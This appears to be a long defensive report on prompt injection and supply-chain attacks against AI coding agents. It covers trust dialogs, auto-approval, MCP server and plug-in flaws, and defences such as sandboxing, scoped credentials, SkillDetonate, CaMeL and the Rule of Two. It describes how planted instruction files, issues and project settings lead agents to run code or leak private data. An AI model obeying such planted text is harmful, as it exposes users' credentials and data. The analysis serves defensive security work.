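ReversingLabs reports that a commit in February added a malicious package to a project as a dependency, and that a coding agent then ran the package's code. Leaked credentials gave the attackers access to the user's cryptocurrency wallets. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and says the group's packages have fooled coding agents more successfully than people. A fair comparison would have to account for how often each encountered the packages. If the account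 is right, an agent's choice of package caused real harm, which did not happen in the Downloads case or Hertz's experiment.

### What the record captures and what it misses

| Incident | Did text steer an agent? | What did the harm | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Intended, but the code that delivered it failed | Nothing | No known damage |
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware already on the machine gave agents instructions | Install script | Credentials posted in public |
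| Cline, February 2026 | Yes, in the project's pipeline | Install script | Unwanted software on users' machines |
| Miasma, June 2026 | Not needed to start the malware | Credential-stealing program | 121 repositories affected |
| Downloads folder, October 2026 | Yes, as far as an attempted installation | Nothing, because monitoring software blocked the package | No known damage |

In these five cases, only conventional software is known to have reached victims. Planted text made the Cline attack possible and nearly did the same in the Downloads case. The table contains no confirmed theft in which an agent read a stranger's text, collected private data and sent it out by itself, as agents did in the GitHub and Azure DevOps demonstrations.

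One explanation is that attackers don't yet need such methods. Install scripts run every time, while whether planted text works depends on the model, the harness and the task. An attacker with a publishing token can reach every user who updates, whether or not they use an agent.

The other explanation is that investigators find what their tools are built to detect. Forever noticed the AGENTS.md file only because it referenced a package already on a list of known malware. If the file had referenced an unknown package, or had contained an instruction to copy a private document into a public issue, that alert would not have gone off. The skill surveys have a similar bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for signs such as stolen fake credentials and unexpected network connections, and a skill that quietly skews an agent's advice produces neither.

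Commercial interest, by contrast, encourages reports about hijacked AI agents. Forever, SafeDep, Socket (where Zanki's report appeared), ReversingLabs and Aikido all sell security products, and such a report attracts more attention than one about another stolen token. This affects which incidents get written up and how much the reports emphasize the AI agent, but it doesn't make them false. SafeDep's report can be checked against a public commit, and the malicious packages existed.

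Outsiders can rarely check what happened on the victims' side. Amazon, Nx and Cline are named because attackers compromised their products, but Forever's customer and the large companies whose agents contacted Hertz are anonymous. Without the agent's transcript and the user's permission settings, readers can't tell whether someone clicked "approve", which would considerably change the lesson to draw from the incident.

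The Nx thefts were unusually easy to count because the attackers left the stolen data in public repositories. If an agent pasted a confidential plan into a pull request that someone later deleted, the victim might never learn of the leak, and no survey described here would include it.

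## Trust prompts and automatic approval: what disabling them achieves

In the Downloads case, monitoring software blocked a malicious package that an agent was about to install. Developers without such software depend on the prompts in their tools, which ask whether to trust a folder or run a command. OWASP notes that many developers let agents act without these prompts, and advises against doing so on untrusted or unfamiliar code. The effect of following that advice depends on which prompt the developer turns back on, because "trust" can refer to several different decisions.

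### Trusting a folder, a tool or a single action

Folder trust covers everything in a project folder. Once a developer grants it, the editor or harness applies the project's settings and loads its instruction files.

When a developer accepts an MCP server, a skill or a hook (a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as the start of a session), the agent also receives any content that the tool passes on. Anthropic tells users to verify that they trust each server, and warns that servers which fetch outside content can expose them to prompt injection. A developer may have good reason to trust Sentry, for example, but not the strangers who can submit error reports to it.

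Approving an action permits one tool call, such as running a command or opening a web page.

Accepting one of these prompts can mean that another never appears. According to VS Code's security guide, MCP servers defined in a project inherit the folder's trust and can start without their own prompt. The table compares what happens in five products. The VS Code row is based on VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, and the Codex row on tests in Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026). The other three rows are based on Utevsky's May 2026 tests in *TrustFall*, a report for the security company Adversa AI.

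| Product | When a developer opens a new folder | What folder trust switches on |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | The folder opens in Restricted Mode, with agents off and no dialog | Agents, the terminal, automated tasks, all project settings and project MCP servers |
| Claude Code | A general trust dialog, with "yes" preselected | Project settings, and any MCP servers those settings approve |
| Codex | A trust dialog | Project settings and MCP servers, but hooks need a separate review |
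| Cursor's command-line agent | A trust dialog that warns about MCP servers, with "trust" preselected | Project MCP servers |
| Gemini CLI | A trust dialog that lists the MCP servers by name, with "trust" preselected | Project MCP servers |

VS Code used to show a dialog too. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) acknowledged complaints that the dialog "keeps coming up for every new folder you open". VS Code now shows a banner instead. Ignoring the banner leaves the folder untrusted, whereas a developer who presses Enter to get past a dialog in the other tools may have trusted the folder.

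Default approval settings for individual actions also differ. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Copilot sessions start with Manual permissions, which let common read-only commands run immediately but require confirmation for riskier ones. Codex sessions inside VS Code can edit project files and run routine local commands, but ask before using the internet or anything outside the project. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the alternative, Manual mode, which asks before most file edits, commands and network connections.

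"Disabling auto-trust" can mean leaving a folder untrusted, refusing its tools, or switching an agent back to manual approval, and each of these stops different things.

### Why a prompt can work when the model has failed

A harness that requires a person's approval before it runs a command still requires that approval when planted text has misled the model. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* calls confirmation of sensitive actions the primary defence against such text.

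Let $p$ be the chance that planted text leads the model to request a harmful action, and $a$ the chance that the user approves the request. If every harmful action triggers a prompt, the chance of harm is

$P = p \times a$.

Auto-approval sets $a$ to 1. In the coding scenarios of the public competition, about 2.5% of attack attempts succeeded. At that rate, a user who approved 20% of harmful requests would face a risk of 0.5% per attempt, while one who approved 93% would face 2.3%, only slightly less than with no prompt. The protection a prompt provides therefore depends almost entirely on how often users reject harmful requests.

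A theft that takes several steps gives the user several chances to stop it. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the agent had to read a private repository and then open a public pull request, and refusing permission for either step would have prevented the leak. The second prompt adds less protection than the first, though, because a user who clicks through one will probably click through the other.

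### One outside pull request, with auto-trust on and off

Suppose a stranger's pull request fixes a small bug, adds the test-suite sentence to AGENTS.md and adds an MCP server to the project's settings. The maintainer's laptop is still configured so that the tests write to a live database. The maintainer downloads the changed project into a new folder, opens it in VS Code and asks an agent to explain the changes.

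| Moment | Auto-trust on | Auto-trust off |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer opens the folder | VS Code trusts it because the maintainer has trusted its parent folder | VS Code opens it with agents off |
| The maintainer wants the agent's help | The agent is available, and the new server can start | The maintainer can inspect the settings first, then has to trust the folder or do without the agent |
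| The agent reads the changed files | No prompt | No prompt |
| The model requests a full test run | The tests run | The harness shows the command and waits |
| The agent writes its explanation | No prompt | No prompt |

Turning off auto-trust lets the maintainer decide whether to start the stranger's server, and then whether to run the tests that reach the database. The second prompt shows a familiar test command, but not the sentence that led to it or the database settings that make it dangerous. The maintainer's best clue is that they asked for an explanation, which shouldn't require running tests. If the task had been to fix a bug, the same request would have looked normal, so a prompt helps most when the planted instruction has little to do with the task.

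The last row has no prompt in either column. If text in the pull request had caused the agent to omit a flaw from its explanation, manual approval would have made no difference.

How the maintainer opens the pull request also matters. If they download it into the existing project folder, which they trusted long ago, they no longer have to decide whether to trust the folder. They might instead examine a stranger's change by having VS Code run an agent in a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. According to VS Code's documentation, worktree sessions always run every tool call without confirmation. A worktree keeps the agent's edits away from the developer's own files but does not limit the agent's access to the rest of the machine.

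### One keypress on a laptop, none in a pipeline

In Utevsky's tests at Adversa, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI all started MCP servers defined by a project as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog for its folder. The servers ran as ordinary programs with the user's full privileges, so they could read keys and source code from other projects. All four tools preselected "yes", so the user could start the servers by pressing Enter once.

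The tools trusted a settings file, and the server started before the model had read or done anything, so this was not prompt injection. Manual approval of actions would not have helped, since the agent had taken no action to approve.

Before version 2.1, users of Claude Code saw a trust dialog with a warning that a project's MCP settings could execute code, and they could trust the folder with its MCP servers off. In version 2.1.129, which Utevsky tested, users were asked only whether they had created or trusted the project, and told that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". This wording understated what users were granting, because an MCP server can also read files elsewhere on the machine.

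Utevsky also found that Claude Code's warnings were inconsistent. If a project's settings tried to switch off permission prompts, the user saw a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. There was no such warning when the settings approved the project's own servers, though these servers can run any program without waiting for the model. He proposes asking about each new server separately, with "no" as the default, and preventing projects from approving their own servers. Both changes would limit what a user can approve with one keypress, without adding prompts to projects that have no servers.

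Organisations can already impose central settings that a project can't override. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* quotes Adversa's technology chief, Alex Polyakov, as saying that the company has seldom seen secure configurations of this kind. His statement is an impression unsupported by a count, and Adversa sells AI security.

Anthropic's GitHub action runs Claude Code in a pipeline without a terminal, so the trust dialog never appears, and the action enables project MCP servers automatically. In Utevsky's demonstration on Adversa's own repository, a server defined in the project sent the job's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address. Advice to "disable auto-trust" doesn't directly apply here. The nearest equivalents are restricting whose changes can start the job, as with the author filter in GitInject,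 or running the agent only on code that people have already reviewed, as Utevsky advises.

### Approval that outlives what the developer saw

Folder trust usually lasts indefinitely, even though the folder's contents keep changing. In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the security company Mindgard reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all stored trust by folder location. In each, its researchers could change an approved project's MCP settings so that the same entry started a different program, which the next session ran without a new approval prompt. For this to work, a developer would only have had to download the latest changes and open the agent as usual.

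The person who makes such a change may have had no access to the project when the developer approved it. A contractor who joins in July, or someone with a stolen token, can take advantage of an approval given in January. Turning off auto-approval for commands doesn't prevent this, because the harness starts the program itself.

Mindgard proposes tying trust to contents. When the user approves a project, the harness would compute a fingerprint $H(c_0)$ of its executable settings and the scripts they refer to. At each later session it would start them only if

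$H(c_t) = H(c_0)$,

where $c_t$ is their current content. Otherwise it would show what had changed, and who had changed it, and ask again. The check can't judge whether a change is harmful, but it does put the change in front of somebody before it takes effect.

Cursor adopted a rule of this kind in July 2025, 13 days after Check Point told the company that Cursor's approval of a server depended only on the server's name. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex similarly fingerprints each hook's definition and skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. However, the fingerprint doesn't cover the scripts that a hook calls, and Codex's project MCP servers get no second review.

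Mindgard also cites VS Code as a product that prompts users again when an MCP server's settings change. That appears to be out of date for servers defined inside a project. VS Code's current guide says that these servers inherit folder trust, and tells developers to review them beforehand, "including changes made by others". Developers who rely on the older behaviour may therefore not get the prompt they expect.

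### Too many places to look

VS Code recommends that developers review the settings before trusting a folder. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs tested how much such a review would have to cover. It took Codex's hook review as given and looked for other project files that could run code between the trust decision and the user's first prompt. In Codex, a project MCP server ran code during that interval. In Claude Code, the project's environment settings made the harness run a program from the repository instead of a standard tool.

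The researchers list hooks, skills, MCP servers, editor tasks, container settings, environment variables, startup files and ordinary programs among the places to check. An attacker who knows a reviewer's habits will put harmful content where the reviewer is least likely to notice it. Publicity about malicious hooks may make developers check hooks more closely without making them more likely to notice harmful content in that place. Datadog Security Labs publishes a search that helps find such settings but warns that an empty result doesn't mean a project is safe.

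Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project as running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The company sells a product that monitors agents for malicious behaviour, so it has an interest in concluding that manual review is not enough, but its two tests support that conclusion.

Attackers already count on developers granting trust. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. VS Code then ran a task from the project. The victims were asked whether to trust the project and agreed, because a job applicant has a strong reason to open a project sent by a recruiter.

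### Commands that run before the question

A trust prompt can't protect users from code that runs before the prompt appears. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents in September 2026. The agents trusted the settings of Git, the program that tracks changes to a project. Those settings can name a program for Git to run, and Git ran it when the agents called Git in the background to check for changed files. The program ran with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

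In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, this happened before the user had accepted the trust dialog, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in. Someone who declined the trust dialog could already have lost their keys.

The attack works only if the project arrives as a complete folder, for instance in an archive or on a shared drive, because an ordinary download through Git doesn't carry these settings. That excludes most pull requests. When Manifold retested on 1 September, four of the eight flaws still worked, including a second route in Claude Code. OpenAI published three entries for flaws of the same type that it had fixed in Codex.

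The problem is older than coding agents and has returned after being fixed. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, a report for the code-analysis company Sonar, describes the same weakness in VS Code and JetBrains editors from 2021 and in earlier versions of Claude Code. By 16 December 2025, Anthropic had patched everything Nizry reported. Manifold found the old startup behaviour again in a June 2026 version, and Anthropic fixed it within three releases.

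A related flaw in Cursor could be exploited through an ordinary download. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that when a developer started Cursor's command-line agent in a new worktree, the agent ran a setup command from a project file before showing the trust prompt. Three days after Manifold's report, Cursor changed the order so that the prompt came first. The command still ran outside the sandbox, even when users had turned the sandbox on.

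Prompts for single actions have had similar gaps. In 2025, GitHub's researcher tested VS Code and found three ways a planted issue could cause harm without any confirmation. In one, the agent edited a settings file, and the change took effect as soon as the agent saved it, before the user could choose to keep or undo it. GitHub and the VS Code team have since fixed all three. None of the flaws in folder or action prompts depended on a user's carelessness, so only the vendors could fix them.

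### Who is responsible after the user says yes

Vendors have mostly declined to treat what happens after the trust prompt as a vulnerability. Anthropic told Adversa that accepting the dialog is consent to the project's full configuration, and that a server starting afterwards is the trust boundary working as designed. It told Mindgard that trusting a workspace includes trusting its later contents, which users should protect through pull requests and code review. OpenAI said that the developer had already trusted the project, that asking again after each change could cause approval fatigue, and that users could face overlapping prompts if several tools each asked about changes. Google closed Mindgard's report as intended behaviour.

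A good argument for this position is that a developer who trusts a project will often build it too, so an attacker could still use the build scripts even if the harness refused to start the project's MCP server. Vendors also have to accept the user's decision at some point, or no tool could ever run project code.

Utevsky doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the boundary, but argues that people can't consent to what the dialog doesn't describe, since a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean the code in the folder, not programs with access to the whole machine. Mindgard adds that no dialog mentions changes by future contributors, and that a reviewer can easily overlook a one-word change to a settings file among forty others.

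The reply is stronger for people who only want to read a project. Someone who asks an agent to explain unfamiliar code may not plan to run it, but must trust the folder to get an answer. The build-script argument fails in this case, and accepting the prompt grants far more permission than the task needs.

Cursor's position is harder to defend. It closed Manifold's report as having no security impact, partly because the attack requires a user to open an attacker's repository. Manifold replied that the product is meant for opening repositories, and that an earlier Cursor flaw with the same precondition had received a high severity score. The vendors' position assumes that users decide before code runs, but in this case the code ran before they had decided.

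### Do people read what they approve?

OpenAI's concern about fatigue has some support from other developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of manual permission prompts. GitHub concedes that asking users to approve every tool call would be tedious, which is why VS Code lets agents read project files without approval.

The 93% is often a sign of good requests, not of careless users, because most of what an agent wants to do is harmless. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, and let $a_h$ and $a_s$ be the shares of harmful and safe requests that users approve. Then

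$0.93 = h\,a_h + (1 - h)\,a_s$.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the overall approval rate differs by only a tenth of a percentage point between users who approve every harmful request and users who refuse them all. The overall rate is therefore almost useless for estimating $a_h$, the approval rate for harmful requests, which is what matters for security. It does show that approval is routine, and someone who says yes more than nine times in ten, all day, has little reason to expect that the next request is one to refuse.

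Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports fewer harmful actions in auto mode than with manual prompts. The company had a model grade the harm in May and June 2026 sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. Real sessions are better evidence than a laboratory task, but users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing different work. The flagged sessions also cover every kind of harmful action, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, so the result may not hold for planted instructions.

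Mindgard counters the fatigue argument by saying that executable settings often stay the same for months, so in an ordinary week most users would see no prompts tied to changes. It offers no measurements, but the reasoning is sound for most projects. Fatigue is a much weaker argument against rare prompts about new programs than against frequent prompts about routine commands. Saved approvals reduce the number of prompts but weaken protection. In VS Code, if a user permanently approves a build command, the approval also covers whatever a later pull request puts in the build script.

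### What disabling auto-trust stops, leaves and costs

The two main forms of disabling auto-trust protect against different harms.

| Harm | Leaving the folder untrusted | Approving actions by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A project setting starts a program | Prevents it, unless the program runs before the prompt | No effect |
| An instruction file leads to a command | Prevents it where the agent can't run or doesn't load the file | Gives the user a chance to refuse |
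| An issue, web page or error report leads to a command | No effect in a folder the user already trusts | Gives the user a chance to refuse |
| Private data leaves through a tool the user has always allowed | No effect in a folder the user already trusts | No effect |
| The agent gives a misleading review or explanation | Prevents it only by keeping the agent from running | No effect |
| Planted text reaches an agent in a pipeline | No effect | No effect without a person to ask |

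Manual approval is most useful against a command that looks out of place, such as installing a package when the user asked for a summary, and least useful against one that fits the task, such as the documented setup step in the 0DIN demonstration. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* points out that the final command wasn't visible in the repository, so a developer asked to approve that step would have seen nothing unusual. Approving a web request also doesn't mean approving the content it returns. VS Code's guide states that Copilot's built-in web tool has no separate prompt for reviewing a page before the model uses it. An older type of session offered one, but VS Code will remove that type in February 2027.

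Trust prompts and manual approval mainly burden the people who handle the most outside material. VS Code's Restricted Mode turns off agents, the terminal, debugging and many extensions, so a maintainer who leaves a stranger's project untrusted has to read it without the agent's help. Manual approval also means the developer can't leave the agent to work alone. One agent in *Beyond the Payload* made 52 tool calls on a single task. If 20 of those needed approval and each took 15 seconds to read properly, the developer would spend five minutes on prompts. Automated jobs have no one to answer the prompts. In a *Feature Request* on Cursor's forum, a user complains that the command-line agent can't use MCP tools in such jobs until somebody has trusted the folder by hand.

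These drawbacks are worth accepting when a developer opens a stranger's repository or pull request on a machine that holds valuable credentials. They are harder to justify for every session on a team's own code, where constant prompts would make developers less likely to notice the rare dangerous request. To separate the two cases easily, VS Code's guidance suggests keeping unfamiliar projects under a different parent folder from trusted ones, so that new downloads don't inherit trust.

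That arrangement bases trust on where a project came from, but an agent can also encounter outside text while working on a trusted project. An agent fixing a bug in the team's own code may open an issue written by a stranger or the documentation of an unfamiliar package, and the folder will still be marked as trusted. A developer who wants to reconsider approval at that point has to keep manual approval on from the start or notice in time that the agent has begun reading outside text.

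## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

The safest assumption is that some planted instructions will get past the scanners, the model and the user, so developers also need to limit in advance what such instructions can achieve. If $p$ and $a$ are again the chances that the model requests a harmful action and that the request goes through, and $L$ is the resulting loss, the expected loss is

$E = p \times a \times L$.

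Training lowers $p$ and manual approval lowers $a$, but both $p$ and $a$ vary with the attacker's wording. Permission limits lower $L$, which depends on how the developer has set up the agent.

### Credentials that fit the task

The test-suite sentence was dangerous because the laptop's settings let the tests overwrite a live database. If the laptop had credentials only for a test database, an agent that followed the sentence would waste a few minutes of computing time and do no other harm.

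An incident described by Pillar Security shows how much damage one broad token can allow. An attacker obtained the token through a misconfigured build pipeline and used it to write to a project's main branch despite its protection rules, delete 97 releases and publish a malicious VS Code extension. The attacker also made the repository private, which permanently erased about 32,000 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. A misled agent with the same token could have done the same.

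The whole attack took less than 45 minutes, so a token that expired after an hour might not have stopped any of it. Limiting the token to posting comments would have prevented the entire attack. Short lifetimes help more against slower attacks, such as when someone finds a key in an old log.

Even a narrow credential has to allow the agent to do its task. The agents in the Comment and Control attacks needed write access to GitHub, and the stolen data left through that access. Somebody also has to create and maintain narrow credentials for each job, and the agent stops whenever a task needs access it doesn't have.

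### Sandboxes and outbound connections

A sandbox enforces limits on files and network connections whatever the model decides. A line in AGENTS.md telling the agent to stay offline can't enforce that. According to VS Code's security guide, "Instructions guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary." In VS Code, the sandbox's limits also hold when a user carelessly approves a command, because approval doesn't widen the sandbox.

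The guide describes several gaps in Copilot's sandbox. The sandbox allows outbound connections by default, so a developer who turns it on without changing its settings restricts file access but does little to prevent a leak. It covers only supported processes, not every tool, and commands inside it may still be able to use the developer's Git and GitHub credentials. Codex's sandbox has a similar gap because it doesn't cover MCP tools.

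Network limits usually work by destination, so a rule that allows connections to GitHub doesn't distinguish between downloading a library and posting a private plan in a public issue. VS Code therefore advises users to check what an action will do at its destination as well as where it goes. What the agent can do at a service it can reach depends on its credentials, so network limits and credential limits are each much weaker without the other.

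Strict limits also break ordinary work. Builds download packages from many places, and a developer whose build fails is tempted to run it outside the sandbox. Instead, VS Code recommends allowing only the path or address the command needs. Strict limits are also harder to apply in organisations that use several agents. Claude and Codex can't enforce the central restrictions that administrators set for Copilot, so VS Code disables both agents when those restrictions apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

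Moving the agent to a cloud machine keeps a bad command away from the laptop's files, but it doesn't protect the services that the cloud session can reach. The laptop's approval and sandbox settings also don't carry over.

### Instruction files from an approved branch

GitInject showed that several models refused a request in a pull request's description but then followed the same request in a newly proposed instruction file. A project can remove this advantage for attackers by having the harness load instruction files and other agent settings only from a branch the owners have approved. The AI reviewer then receives the proposed AGENTS.md as part of the change under review, not as instructions to follow.

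This must be combined with a rule that named owners approve every change to those files. Otherwise, an attacker only has to wait for someone to merge the file. It matters most in pipelines, where nobody is there to answer a trust dialog.

Loading settings from the approved branch should stop the same attacks as deleting Markdown files, without hiding documentation from the reviewer, provided the harness applies the rule to every type of configuration file. The evidence for this is indirect, because Isbarov and colleagues tested only the cruder measure of deleting the files.

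Text in descriptions, issues and source files still reaches the model. Owners can also approve an instruction, such as the test-suite sentence, that does harm only on some machines. The main drawback is that contributors can't test a change to the instructions in the pull request that proposes it.

### Pinning an add-on, and checking the pin

Owner review covers the project's own files but not the add-ons that developers install. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plug-ins run with all of the user's permissions and that reinstalling one without a pinned version fetches whatever is then on its default branch. A malicious commit to that branch would reach everyone who later installs the plug-in without pinning a version. A single plug-in can also now reach users of several products. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announces a shared format,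 published with AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, for packaging skills and MCP servers.

Pinning ties an add-on to one reviewed version. The marketplace's catalogue records that version's commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint computed from its contents and history. The agent should run the add-on only if the installed commit has the same hash.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, left out this comparison. They requested the pinned commit but never verified what they received. Whoever controlled the plug-in's repository could therefore supply different code, which ran with the user's permissions while the plug-in still appeared to be pinned. The attack didn't require the user to click anything, and a careful review of the pinned version gave no protection.

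To fix this, the agent only has to check what is on the disk after installation and stop if it doesn't match the pin, according to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026). The table shows the situation on 27 September, when Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released it on 16 June, without mentioning the fix in the release notes |
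| Codex | 0.146.0 | Listed the new check in its changelog |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Published no change that verifies the installed commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

Users who rely on release notes to decide when to update could not have known that the Claude Code release mattered. GitHub's documentation described a pinned plug-in as unaffected by later changes in its repository.

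AIR's headline, "millions of agents affected", needs qualifying because an attacker must first control the repository of a plug-in that the victim uses. AIR also writes that a marketplace could block one variant by accepting only plug-ins hosted on GitHub, which suggests that many GitHub-hosted plug-ins were not exposed to it. The company sells its own marketplace. Still, stolen maintainer accounts are fairly common in supply chain attacks, and pinning is meant to protect users when that happens.

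Even when pinning works, it only preserves the version somebody reviewed. It doesn't cover content that an add-on fetches while running, or responses from an MCP server that someone else hosts. Pinning also delays security fixes, because every update needs a new review.

### Running a skill before anyone installs it

A pin preserves whatever passed review, so the review has to be accurate. Static scanners either miss many malicious skills or flag many harmless ones. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) proposes judging a skill by what it does. Its system, SkillDetonate, runs each skill once before installation.

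1. A coding agent loads the skill in an isolated container and carries out its instructions, including any that appear only during the run.
2. When something tries to read a sensitive file, such as a key, the system supplies a harmless marker in place of the secret.
3. Monitoring software follows the marker through files, programs and the model's own output.
4. The system reports the skill if marked data goes to an unapproved address, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

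SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the malicious skills in a controlled benchmark, and 94.8% when the researchers added an independent set of attacks. It caught 87.3% of 622 malicious skills from public registries, taken from MalSkillBench. It wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless skills. Without the markers, it wrongly flagged 16%, because a skill that only opens a sensitive file then looks much like one that sends its contents elsewhere.

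The 2.0% false alarm rate comes from three skills out of 150, all versions of the same 50, so the true rate could easily be two or three times as high. If the 2.0% is accurate, then in a registry of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, SkillDetonate would catch about 140 and raise about 2,000 false alarms. One alarm in 15 would be real, compared with one in 150 for Sentry's full mode. At 153 seconds per skill, scanning the registry would take about 4,250 hours of machine time, which could be spread over many machines.

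Most of the misses on registry skills occurred because the test agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, which left nothing to observe. A user's agent might follow the same instruction. The researchers also kept only registry skills whose harm shows up in system activity, so the results don't cover a skill that skews what an agent tells its user.

### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

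SkillDetonate examines add-ons, but an agent also reads issues and web pages that nobody can test in advance. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which keeps such text away from the model that decides what to do. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

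1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model never sees the notes.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and the address.
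4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses it. The system can also ask the user.

Text that an attacker plants in the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model finishes the plan before anything opens the notes. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and Willison's earlier two-model design would have sent the document there. CaMeL's labels show that the address came from the notes, and the policy can block sending a private document to someone with no right to read it. This check on who may read the data was missing when an agent copied a salary from a private repository into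 a public pull request.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that such policies apply to one call at a time, so CaMeL can't naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved". The paper's extension checks the finished plan against such rules before any tool runs. A project could use it to reject any plan that merges a change without a person's approval.

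### How much usefulness CaMeL gives up

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accordingly describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable, but later tests found a much larger drop.

| Test | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentDojo, SecureClaw's comparison | CaMeL 29 of 97, SecureClaw 59 of 97 | None in 629 for CaMeL |
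| AgentDojo banking tasks, policies off | 67% to 71% | 5 in 622 completed runs |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, policies on | 37.5% | None in 588 completed runs |

*SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed. The banking results come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026), which also presents an alternative. It compares CaMeL with and without its policies on the same two models, so its figures show more clearly where the loss comes from. The policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks, because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on what it has read, such as paying the amount stated in a bill.

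The policies also prevented few attacks in that test, because most had already failed. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop it. However, the benchmark's attacks are fixed. An attacker who knew the design would target the data instead of the plan, and only the policies help against attacks on the data.

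The agent that Garby and colleagues built can declare, while planning, that it will rely on certain untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the harmless tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task where the user had told the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed. The attacker had replaced the file and received the payment. When the user has told the agent to follow a file, no label can show that the request in the file is false.

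Companies often divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically hold when they do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent read the database and another sent the message, each with its own CaMeL. The first agent treated text planted in the database as data and passed it on. The coordinator then put the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague. A coding setup in which one agent summarises issues and another fixes them has the same weakness.

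The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's immunity. Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, also co-wrote the paper.

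Most of the failures on harmless tasks happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before it had seen any data. Stronger models lost less performance, probably because they anticipated more of what the data might contain. AgentDojo's tasks are office work such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL is likely to suit bug fixing less well, because the programmer or agent usually can't know the next step until they see the latest error message. CaMeL's designers and Willison also acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who have to approve many exceptions will get tired and say yes.

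### Meta's Rule of Two and OpenAI's guidance

Some rules restrict which abilities an agent can combine, without changing how it works inside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does.

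The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers making changes, so it applies to an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, covered the rule in the same post as *The Attacker Moves Second*, which shows that adaptive attacks get past published defences against prompt injection. The rule addresses that problem because it works without anyone having to recognise an attack.

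As a principle rather than a system, it has no attack success rate of its own, but other results bear on it. The GitHub MCP demonstration had all three properties in one session, and removing any one of them would have stopped the leak. Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment exposes a loophole. A team could give each agent two properties or fewer and still build a system with all three, if text from one agent reaches another as a trusted request. A new session that starts from the old session's notes could have the same problem.

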